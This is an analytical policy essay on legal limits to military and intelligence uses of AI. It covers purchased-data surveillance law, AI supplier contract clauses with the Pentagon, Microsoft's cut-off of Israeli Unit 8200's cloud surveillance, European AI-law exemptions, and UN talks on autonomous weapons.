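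Waldron's argument supports obeying a decision that a legislature has made, but it gives much less support to a practice that the legislature has never considered. A private citizen may usually do something that no law mentions, whereas officials traditionally have to point to a legal power before they act. Senator Cotton's defence of the FBI, that anyone else can buy the data, treats the Bureau like a private citizen. But unlike an ordinary customer, the Bureau can arrest the people in the files. The contracts count a practice as "lawful" whether the public's representatives debated and allowed it or nobody has forbidden it yet.

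### Records in someone else's hands

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the police need a judge's warrant for most searches of private matters. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. This rule, known as the third-party doctrine, let the police get a suspect's bank records (*United States v. Miller*, 1976) and a list of the numbers he had dialled (*Smith v. Maryland*, 1979) without a warrant.

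*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) narrowed the third-party doctrine, under which the Fourth Amendment generally does not protect information people share with a company. The FBI had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records under a court order that required less evidence than a warrant. The Court held, five to four, that this was a search and needed a warrant, because such records give a detailed picture of a person's life and people don't really choose to share them. The majority called its decision narrow and did not consider collection for foreign affairs or national security.

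In *Carpenter*, the government had compelled a phone company to produce location records. Data brokers sell such records willingly, and the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read the decision as requiring a warrant for data it buys. The agency has a point, since a shopkeeper who offers the police his own security footage has not been searched. But the Court's reasoning rested largely on what location records reveal, which is the same whether the government demands them or buys them. The broker's consent is also not the phone owner's consent. Until a court decides the question for bulk purchases, government lawyers can adopt the reading that favors their agencies.

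Statutes leave a similar gap. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 stops phone and internet companies from simply giving customers' records to the government, but Congress wrote it before smartphone apps existed, and it generally doesn't cover a broker who bought the records from an app maker. The Pentagon's manual for its intelligence staff counts anything a member of the public can buy as publicly available, and lets staff collect such information about Americans for an authorised mission. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts federal files on how people worship or protest, with an exception for authorised law enforcement. Most of the law that applies to agencies buying data therefore concerns the purpose of the purchase and the handling of the files, and very little of it requires an agency to get a judge's approval first.

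### One set of profiles under two contracts

Suppose a defence intelligence office buys a year of phone location and browsing records covering two million residents of a port city. It uses an AI model to match each phone to a name based on where the phone is at night. The model then writes a page on each person's work, health, religion and politics, and ranks everyone by how likely they are to have ties to a foreign government.

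If the contract forbids mass surveillance of Americans, then on any ordinary reading the office has broken it by the time the model starts attaching names to phones. Nearly all of the two million people are under no suspicion, and it makes no difference that the purchase was legal. The office's lawyers could reply that surveillance means watching people or collecting information about them, while the model only read files the office already held. That argument is weak but not absurd, which explains why the draft framework by the former DeepMind researcher covers at length what counts as acquiring data.

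Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the lawyers would instead check whether the office had authority to buy the records, whether it is looking for foreign agents and has written that purpose down, and whether its procedures limit who sees the profiles and how long the office keeps them. If all of this holds, the project goes ahead and the supplier has no contractual ground to object. OpenAI's February wording probably leads to the same result, because monitoring under written procedures is not "unconstrained". Under the wording reported for Google, an analyst who reads each profile before anyone acts on it might count as appropriate human oversight.

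OpenAI's March addition changes the answer because it expressly mentions purchased data. The office could still argue, based on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", that it was looking for foreigners and that the Americans were incidental. A bolder lawyer could argue that the opening phrase, "Consistent with applicable laws", means the clause forbids nothing that the law allows. But that reading would make the addition pointless, and courts usually avoid reading contract terms that way.

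The two kinds of contract would treat most other requests the same way. Neither would stop the office from checking which phones were on a pier the night somebody sabotaged a ship. Both would forbid profiling a president's opponents to help his re-election campaign, because that is illegal anyway. They differ only on conduct that is legal, or arguably legal, but that most people would call mass surveillance. The dispute was about that conduct, though it may be a small share of what the Pentagon does.

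OpenAI says that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and was not planning any. The Pentagon may have been sincere but not have counted analyzing purchased data as surveillance. If so, the March wording added a real restriction, one stricter than the law as the Defense Intelligence Agency reads it. The Pentagon accepted that wording the day before Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, so it did not consistently apply the principle that a supplier may ask for nothing beyond the law.

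### A directive the Pentagon can rewrite

The law on autonomous weapons is even more limited. No American statute bans them. International humanitarian law applies to them as it does to any weapon, but the main American rules specific to them are in Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which the deputy secretary of defense signed in January 2023.

The Pentagon's directive allows weapons that choose and attack their own targets without a person approving each one. It requires realistic testing, a legal review, and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before deployment, though human-supervised defences against sudden attacks on ships or bases are exempt. In an urgent case, the deputy secretary can waive the senior officials'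 approval but not the legal review. A drone that hunts people over a wide area by itself could meet all these requirements if the officials were satisfied. What the rules cover is also open to dispute. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) says that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

Because the directive is an internal order, the secretary or his deputy can replace it without a vote or a public hearing. A law of December 2023 requires the Pentagon only to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days after a change. Changes are likely. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* describes a hearing in May 2026 at which Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, noted that the Pentagon wanted to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to $55 billion.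 She asked Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, whether the rules were keeping pace. He said the directive "absolutely needs updating" and that he expected such policies to change more often. His examples were machines that search for mines in the Strait of Hormuz and a space-based interceptor that would have about 90 seconds to hit a Chinese missile. Few people would insist on a human decision about each mine, but the secretary or his deputy could loosen the rules for weapons aimed at people just as easily.

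For a supplier, this makes the weapons clause partly circular. The clause restricts the customer wherever the customer's own policy requires human control, and the customer writes that policy. OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes cannot weaken it. In the published wording, a date appears beside the directive, in the sentence on testing. Even if OpenAI is right that the other references are also fixed, the 2023 version of the directive permits autonomous weapons, and it uses the term "human judgment" where the contract uses "human control". Fixing that version in place does not meet OpenAI's stated red line, which is that its technology not be used to direct autonomous weapons at all.

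OpenAI's technical arrangements may limit autonomous weapons more than the clause does. The company runs its models in the cloud under its own safety systems, not on drones or other devices, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. That is plausible for a drone whose radio link an enemy can jam. But a weapon with a working link could get its targets from a remote model, and the limit would then depend on whether OpenAI's filters and security-cleared staff detected this use.

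### Secret uses and secret contracts

Courts can only correct what somebody brings before them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because the challengers could not show that the government had intercepted, or was about to intercept, their own communications. The residents of the port city would have the same difficulty. People mistakenly hit by an American weapon have even less chance of getting a ruling. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit refused to decide whether the United States had been wrong to destroy a Sudanese medicine factory with cruise missiles, holding that courts may not second-guess such a decision.

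Leaks and internal investigations sometimes expose secret government abuses, but they are slow and depend on someone being willing to look. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked an order that showed the agency collecting phone records in bulk from a Verizon company. The American Civil Liberties Union was a customer of that company, so it could now prove that the program affected it. In 2015 an appeals court held the program unlawful, though a secret court had been approving it since 2006. In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that three of the department's agencies had bought phone location data without following privacy rules, and that an employee had allegedly used the data to track coworkers.

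Defenders of the law can reply that private terms are no more accountable. Google's contract is classified, and OpenAI chose which paragraphs of its contract to publish. A citizen described in one of the profiles is not a party to either contract and would have little hope of suing over a breach. The supplier can also waive a limit for a good customer or quietly agree to new wording. These points are all true, and they defeat any claim that usage policies could replace legislation.

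The case against supplier terms is weaker when they supplement legislation. A supplier that can see how the customer uses the model is one more party that could notice abuse. OpenAI says that it can verify compliance independently and could terminate the contract after a violation, but it would lose revenue by doing so, and secrecy rules might stop it from explaining why. Google has reportedly promised to adjust its filters on request, which gives up part of even that check. Supplier limits are therefore most useful as a stopgap where the law does not cover a use and the supplier can see what is happening. A statute could do more by defining surveillance to include purchased data, requiring a judge's approval and letting the people affected sue.

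### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several such statutes, most of them as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes bills introduced around June 2026, mainly by Democrats. Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin each had one, and Mark Kelly wrote another with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Jack Reed and Chris Coons, senior Democrats on defence, introduced the version that got furthest. The Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted most of it into the draft bill for 2027, along with substantial parts of Kelly's. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) presents Kelly's provision as a way to keep lethal force under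 human authority.

The committee's text would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law, so a defense secretary could no longer change those parts without Congress. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but makes it more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that weapons work against enemies who adapt, although the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. A separate provision would bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, a ban that three Democrats and the Republican Ken Buck sought in 2023.

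The text would not ban autonomous weapons, and it includes language urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology. It therefore falls well short of Anthropic's limit on weapons, which may be why Republicans could accept it. Its protections against domestic surveillance are also less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' bills, although existing law has a larger gap on surveillance than on weapons. The most direct way to address purchased data is still the warrant rule that members of both parties tried and failed to enact before Section 702 lapsed.

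The defence bill then stalled for reasons that had little to do with AI. On 14 July Senate Democrats blocked debate on it over Trump's handling of the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*. This held up rules that their own colleagues had written. Eight days later the House passed its version largely along party lines. That version includes a program for reporting AI failures across the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

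In October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put firm limits in the final bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*). Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported in mid-November that committee staff were negotiating a compromise without a Senate vote. On 1 December members were still trying to attach export controls on AI chips, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both versions expire. The Democrats won both chambers in November, so Reed would probably chair the Senate committee when it starts again. He could write stricter rules on surveillance, but Trump would still have to sign them, or enough Republicans would have to help override his veto.

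## Microsoft, Israeli military surveillance and the national security exemptions

In September 2025 Microsoft cut off part of Israel's military from some of the services it sold to the country's defence ministry, after finding signs that the military had used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians, apparently in breach of Microsoft's terms. No court or regulator had ordered Microsoft to do so. Months later, the Pentagon excluded another American supplier over that supplier's terms.

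### From a clean review to a cut-off

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency, comparable to America's National Security Agency. In 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the unit then worked with the company to move intelligence material to Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a reprint of the Guardian's report, describes a system that let officers record, replay and analyse the mobile calls of the whole population of Gaza and the West Bank. People in the unit described its scale as "a million calls an hour". Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the recordings had helped officers prepare air strikes.

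According to Fortune, the Associated Press reported early in 2025 that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI products rose nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Microsoft (2025) replied in May with the results of its first review. It said it had interviewed dozens of employees, hired an outside firm, and found no evidence that its technology had harmed anyone in Gaza or that Israel's defense ministry had broken Microsoft's terms.

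On 6 August the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call published their investigation. It drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence, according to TRT World's *Israel uses Microsoft to store “a million calls an hour”*. Nine days later Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to review the matter again. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He did not name the unit or state outright that it had broken the rules, but the Guardian's sources said Microsoft had told Israeli officials the week before that it had.

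The first review probably failed because it relied on the wrong people. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, says that staff in Israel, some of them former members of Unit 8200, appeared to understand the project's military purpose, and that "those who knew most told the least".

### What the rule said

Smith stated the rule as "we do not provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians" and wrote that Microsoft's standard terms of service forbid such use. The rule covers civilians everywhere, unlike Anthropic's limit, which protects only Americans.

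The published terms are less direct. As of August 2026, Microsoft's acceptable use policy for online services did not mention mass surveillance. It barred customers from breaking the law or using a service "to violate the rights of others", a phrase nearly as general as "respect human dignity". A separate code of conduct for AI services is more specific. The version in force in mid-2025 banned unlawful surveillance, and also "ongoing surveillance" or persistent tracking of a person through their personal data without their valid consent. Read literally, that would stop any intelligence agency from using Microsoft's AI to follow even one terrorist suspect, since suspects do not consent. Storing recordings is not an AI service, so Microsoft had to rely on the general terms for that.

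One text is therefore too vague to decide the case, and the other is too strict for any spy agency to obey. Microsoft enforced a rule somewhere between the two and decided for itself how strict to make it. That discretion mattered little here, because few people would dispute that recording an entire population's calls is mass surveillance, but it would matter more if an agency recorded only the men of one town.

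### What stopped and where the data went

Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. Under its terms, it will suspend a service only as far as reasonably necessary, and it kept selling software, other cloud services and language translation to the ministry. It also continued its work protecting Israel from cyber attacks.

The recordings had probably been moved by then. The Guardian's sources said that the archive, as much as 8,000 terabytes, left the Netherlands in early August, within days of the investigation's publication and some seven weeks before the cut-off. They said Unit 8200 planned to move it to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the Guardian's questions, and nobody has publicly confirmed where the data ended up. Microsoft's final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, cites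 public reports of a planned transfer to a competitor.

The military could also have moved the work to another part of Azure. An Associated Press report carried by SecurityWeek says Microsoft would not explain how it would stop the military from using any of its hundreds of other subscriptions. An Israeli security official said the decision would do "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. He had reason to play down the loss, but the early transfer makes his claim plausible. Microsoft stopped supplying the surveillance system, but no public evidence shows that the military recorded fewer calls by people in Gaza or the West Bank as a result.

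In May 2026 Microsoft announced that the head of its Israeli business, Alon Haimovich, was leaving. *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, reports that headquarters had investigated whether his office was open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems, and had then examined other military units. Several managers responsible for governance also left, and Microsoft France temporarily took over the Israeli business.

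Microsoft published its final report on 4 June, with Covington's factual findings unchanged. The company promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, periodic reviews of sensitive projects, and an anonymous channel for staff concerns. It also said it would review how it manages security clearances outside the United States. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry into Israel’s use* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that the inquiry examined whether some employees in Tel Aviv felt torn between the company and the military. A clearance can make that conflict a legal one, because an employee who has one may be forbidden to tell headquarters what the customer is doing.

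The report does not mention the departures or repeat the May 2025 claim that Microsoft had found no evidence of harm to people in Gaza.

### Why Microsoft could enforce the rule

Microsoft did not need to negotiate a new limit with Israel, because the ministry had bought its services on the same terms as other customers. Amazon and Google hold the contracts for Nimbus, the Israeli government's main cloud program. Globes reports that, unlike Microsoft, they agreed to extensive use of their technology by the security forces. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026), they also committed to building data centres in Israel to keep government data beyond the reach of foreign regulators. Unit 8200's recordings were stored in the Netherlands on machines Microsoft controlled, and European law applied to the company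 there. Globes reports that legal risk in Europe was one of the concerns at Microsoft's headquarters, so public law may have influenced the company's decision without being enforced.

A general rule was of little use without evidence. Microsoft promises customers that it will not read their files, which protects sensitive data such as hospital records but also kept the company from examining the recordings. Neither Microsoft nor Covington opened the ministry's files. They worked from invoices, internal documents and messages, which can show that a customer is storing a lot of data but not what the data contains. Smith thanked the Guardian for information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

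Employees and investors had been pressing Microsoft for months. In April 2025 the company fired two employees who had disrupted its fiftieth anniversary celebration, according to TRT World's *Microsoft disables Israeli defence ministry's use of its cloud, AI services*. The worker-led campaign No Azure for Apartheid wanted Microsoft to end all ties with the Israeli military, and shareholders demanded more openness about those ties. This pressure helped bring about the first review, which cleared the company. Microsoft acted only after the journalists produced specific evidence that could embarrass it. Some of that evidence came from people inside Microsoft, so the effect of the reporting is hard to separate from that of the earlier pressure.

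Israel also had less power over Microsoft than the American government has. It could take its business elsewhere, and to some extent it has. The Decoder, citing Globes, reports that military IT units have moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, and that the ministry wants to renew its Microsoft contract at the end of 2026 on a smaller scale. But unlike the United States, Israel could not bar a large part of Microsoft's customers from using its products, as Hegseth tried to do with Anthropic, or order the company to cooperate under American law. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 listed Microsoft among the companies from which the National Security Agency obtained foreigners' communications, under a statute that gave the companies little choice.

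### Too little, or unfair to Israel

A critic quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025) objected that Microsoft had disabled "a small subset of services to only one unit" and left most of its contract with the military intact. Amnesty International welcomed the decision but wanted more. In October it joined Human Rights Watch in publishing a letter asking Microsoft to suspend all business contributing to grave abuses by Israeli authorities (*Israel/Palestine*, 2025). When Haimovich left, No Azure for Apartheid accused the company of scapegoating a few individuals, according to Truthout's *Microsoft Ousts Head of Israeli Branch Over Use of Tech*.

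Some of these critics were asking for a different norm, one that would bar companies from supplying certain customers at all. Far fewer people would accept that norm than a rule against mass surveillance, which does not forbid selling word processors to an army, even one accused of genocide. A UN commission of inquiry accused Israel of genocide in September 2025, and Israel denies the charge. The objection about scope is stronger where it concerns the surveillance itself. Microsoft could not know whether other subscriptions served the same purpose without checking, and it has not explained how it would check.

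Israel's defenders can argue that Unit 8200's surveillance was meant to prevent attacks. Hamas had killed about 1,200 people and taken hostages, and its members used the same phone networks as everyone else. If an agency doesn't know in advance who is planning an attack, a full archive lets it go back to calls that seemed innocent at the time. They can add that other countries also intercept foreigners' calls in bulk. Smith wrote that Microsoft had applied its principle "in every country around the world" for over two decades, but he gave no example of another intelligence agency that it had cut off. Microsoft also acted against an ally at war without reading any of the files.

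Microsoft says it invited the Israeli ministry to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms, which is more than the Pentagon offered Anthropic before excluding it. The archive's usefulness is not a defense, because the rule forbids mass surveillance whether or not it works. The complaint that Microsoft applies the rule inconsistently is harder to dismiss. Smith said in 2019 that Microsoft had refused to sell a California police force facial recognition for its cars and body cameras, which is some evidence of even-handedness at home. But a company loses much less by turning down a police force than it would by cutting off the National Security Agency. Until Microsoft enforces the rule against a customer that can punish it, outsiders can't tell whether the rule applies to every customer or only to weaker ones.

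### Why European AI law does not reach military surveillance

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most extensive AI law in any democracy, and it bans some uses of AI. However, Article 2(3) excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a ministry or a private contractor. Because of the word "exclusively", if an army lends its face-recognition system to the police for ordinary crime, the Act applies to that use. Similarly, a company that sells one product to both hospitals and armies must still meet the Act's requirements for the civilian market.

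The exclusion widened during the negotiations. In 2021, the European Commission proposed leaving out only systems for exclusively military purposes. In December 2022, the member states' governments added defence and national security in their joint position. The European Parliament's text of June 2023 omitted this addition, but the governments got it into the final law. They relied on the Treaty on European Union, under which national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2020 that a national security purpose does not by itself free a state from EU law when it requires telecom companies to keep or hand over data. An explicit exclusion makes it harder to extend that reasoning to AI.

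There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. The AI Act is mainly a product safety law that relies on technical files, public registration and market inspections, and an intelligence agency can't disclose everything these require to outsiders. The Act's preamble also says that international law is the better framework for the use of lethal force. But the exclusion depends on the system's purpose, which the government using it is the first to state. A ministry that wanted to track protesters could call them a threat to national security, and a challenger would have to disprove that from outside the government.

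Removing the exclusion would not have brought Unit 8200 under the Act. The Act covers foreign users of AI when they use the results inside the EU, and the unit used its results in Gaza and the West Bank. None of the Act's bans covers storing and searching intercepted calls either.

The Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 states that also runs the European Court of Human Rights, has an AI treaty with similar gaps. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires parties to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 3 excludes national defence entirely, as the organisation's 1949 founding statute does. The convention lets each party decide whether to apply it to national security work, with the "understanding" that this work will still comply with international law, including human rights law. The treaty still covers ordinary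 policing.

Campaigners opposed the national security clause while governments were drafting the treaty. But the drafters wanted countries outside Europe to join, including the United States and Israel, which both took part in the talks, and a stricter text might have deterred them. Both signed on 5 September 2024, the day the treaty opened for signature, while Unit 8200's system was running. Signing did not require Israel to change anything, and even if it ratified the treaty, it could exclude the unit's work from it.

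The convention takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. No signatory had ratified it when Microsoft acted, a year after it opened for signature. The Council of Europe's treaty office lists any later ratifications.

### What human rights and privacy law still cover

These exemptions leave older obligations in place. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which Israel ratified in 1991, forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with anyone's privacy or correspondence. Israel maintains that the covenant does not bind it outside its own territory. The International Court of Justice rejected that position in a 2004 advisory opinion, but advisory opinions cannot be enforced. Israel has also not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the covenant's committee.

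In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that a state may intercept communications in bulk for national security, but only with independent authorisation at the start and supervision throughout. It found that Britain's system fell short. The judgment gives some support to Israel's defenders, because it accepts that bulk interception can be lawful, but governments must meet its conditions even when they invoke national security. Israel is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, so a Palestinian whose calls Unit 8200 recorded cannot bring a case against Israel in that court.

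European data protection law may apply to Microsoft as the supplier. It covers companies established in the EU wherever the people in the data live, and its national security exemption covers the activities of member states, not those of a foreign army. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties has complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, because Microsoft has its European headquarters there, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland*. The council alleges that the processing of the data "facilitated war crimes, crimes against humanity, and genocide". Most duties under this law fall on whoever decides why the data are processed, here the Israeli military, and Microsoft can argue that it never knew what the files contained. The regulator has powers to test that claim which journalists lack, but the recordings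 have reportedly been moved out of Europe.

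## States' negotiations on autonomous weapons and military AI

The EU's AI Act leaves lethal force to international law. In war, this is chiefly international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits the means of war. Nearly every state accepts its main principles, so it is the best existing candidate for a norm that applies equally to American, Chinese, Russian and Israeli officers. Governments have argued in Geneva since 2017 about whether those principles are specific enough to govern autonomous weapons.

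### Principles that nearly every state accepts

Every state has joined the Geneva Conventions of 1949, and about 175 have joined Additional Protocol I of 1977, which contains the main rules on attacks. The United States, Israel, India and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, but the United States accepts the core of those rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they sign a treaty.

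The principle of distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives, not at civilians or their property. It also rules out weapons that nobody can direct at a particular military target. A related rule protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Lawyers judge this by what the commander could reasonably have known beforehand, so a strike that does far more harm than expected may still have been lawful.

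The principle of precaution requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and call the attack off if it becomes clear that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive.

The Martens clause began as a compromise at the Hague peace conference of 1899, where governments could not agree whether civilians who fought an occupying army were lawful fighters. The Russian delegate Fyodor Martens proposed that people in cases the treaty didn't cover would still have the protection of custom, the laws of humanity and the "dictates of the public conscience". Later treaties repeat the clause in slightly different words.

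Some campaigners argue that, under the Martens clause, public revulsion at killing by machine already makes autonomous weapons unlawful. The record better supports a narrower reading, that the clause only stops governments from treating a treaty's silence as permission. The International Court of Justice cited the clause in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons but did not conclude that using them would be unlawful in every case. Governments have not treated public conscience as a rule by itself, though it can be a reason to write a new one.

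### One drone over a supply road

Suppose an officer sends a drone to circle for three hours above ten kilometres of enemy supply road and attack any vehicle that matches a stored profile of a military lorry. Nobody approves the individual strikes, and the officer doesn't know which lorry the drone will hit, or when.

Existing law governs much of this attack. If the officer knows that the software confuses lorries with buses, she must not launch the drone. She must find out what civilian traffic uses the road, and choose a quieter hour if that wouldn't lose the military advantage. If an observer reports that refugees have started using the road, she must recall the drone if she can. She and her commanders bear these duties, and states in the Geneva talks agreed in 2019 that people cannot pass responsibility to a machine.

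In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, then goes back to carrying civilians before the strike. A human observer might notice the change, but a drone working from a stored profile might not. The ICRC would therefore restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. That would exclude a commercial lorry hired to carry shells, which is a lawful target only while the army is using it. Existing law contains no such restriction, so an officer may use an autonomous weapon against the hired lorry during that time if she meets her other legal duties.

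The timing of the proportionality judgement is also unclear. At launch the road is empty, but two hours later a fuel lorry stops beside a market and the drone destroys it. If the whole patrol counts as one attack, the officer made the judgement at launch and may have made it reasonably. If each strike is a separate attack, someone should have judged whether this one was proportionate, and nobody did. The rules date from a time when a person who fired a weapon usually knew what it was about to hit, and they don't specify how far ahead an officer may make the judgement.

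The law plainly protects a soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands. It is disputed whether the law also forbids using an autonomous weapon that usually, but not always, recognises surrender, and no treaty sets an acceptable error rate. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of violations. It wants a ban on any autonomous weapon whose target profile represents a person.

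The four principles are thus specific enough to condemn a reckless launch, but they don't settle the main dispute between supporters and opponents of new rules, which is how much a careful officer may leave to the drone.

### What 128 states agreed in September 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties include all the major military powers, according to the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. A group of government experts has met under the convention since 2017. In 2023 the parties told the group to produce "elements of an instrument" without prejudging whether the instrument would be a treaty, so the experts drafted its contents before its legal form was decided.

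Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the UN group on lethal autonomous weapons, wrote a draft in 2024 and revised it through 30 days of formal meetings. The group adopted its report on 5 September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that "nearly 130 countries" had taken a first step towards possible treaty talks.

Governments had failed for years to agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. An American statement, *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), gives the example of a missile that can recognise tanks. The American military calls the missile semi-autonomous if an operator fires it at a particular tank, but autonomous if the operator sends it to loiter over an area and find tanks for itself. Because the classification depends on how the missile is used, a ban on a kind of hardware would cover either too much or too little.

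The agreed description applies to systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening. In a transcript published by the United Nations, In den Bosch said that the description depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered and rejected wording based on a system's purpose or main function. He also distinguished a group of targets that personnel have chosen, such as a particular enemy formation, from a category from which the machine chooses. On that reading, the officer's drone is an autonomous weapon because it selects which lorries to attack. If she had sent it against one convoy she had already identified, it would apparently fall outside the description.

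The report also affirms that complying with humanitarian law requires human judgement and control, restricts systems that cannot comply, and includes measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what was cut in the last week of talks, when states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes. The final text no longer covers design and development. It refers only to humanitarian law, whereas an earlier draft referred to all international law, which includes human rights law. It also drops the references to ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

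In August the ICRC had called some of this language essential, because an officer who can't predict a weapon's behaviour can't limit its effects. A softer requirement survived, that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect. Under the report, the officer would need to exercise judgement and control over her drone, but the report would not specify how long or how far it could operate, or whether she could use it to target soldiers.

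### The objections and the November conference

States next had to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty, and support for doing so had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 of the convention's members, a majority.

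At a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate said that humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that he saw no convincing case for additional restrictions. He argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide for itself how people control them. If these weapons ever do hit the wrong person less often than soldiers, a ban would lead to more deaths. But a norm of human control is almost impossible to break if each state chooses its own form of control.

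The United States praised the September report and asked for more time. Its delegate said the group still had to explain how the existing rules apply to these weapons and when a state should review a modified system. That request makes it harder to argue that existing law is sufficient as it stands. An American lawyer could reply that explaining a rule is different from adding one, and that armies will follow guidance their own experts helped to write. The reply is fair in the case of the market and the fuel lorry, where the dispute is about what proportionality already requires. It does not apply to the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people, which would be a new rule.

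Israel has argued in the talks for years that existing law is adequate and that autonomy can make attacks more precise. With Russia, the United States, China and others, it insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will. In 2025 it joined Russia and the United States in voting against a General Assembly resolution that envisaged negotiations. India, which has not called for a treaty either, warned the September meeting against stigmatising a technology that is still developing and said states live in "different security realities".

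The review conference opened on 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of starting negotiations, but the United States was among those opposed, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

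The conference gave the experts a mandate to develop, over the next two years, an instrument on how to apply and implement humanitarian law. In 2028 they are to recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) adds that procedural disputes kept the conference from its ordinary task of reviewing the convention, and that campaigners complained of being shut out of many discussions.

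Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", though she admitted that the secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026 (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). Her claim has some merit, since the new mandate is for an instrument and the previous one was for a list of elements. But Austria had warned in September that another round of deliberation would not settle the points that had divided the experts in their last week. The new mandate also does not require any opponent of a treaty to change its position.

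### What the consensus rule does to a norm's content

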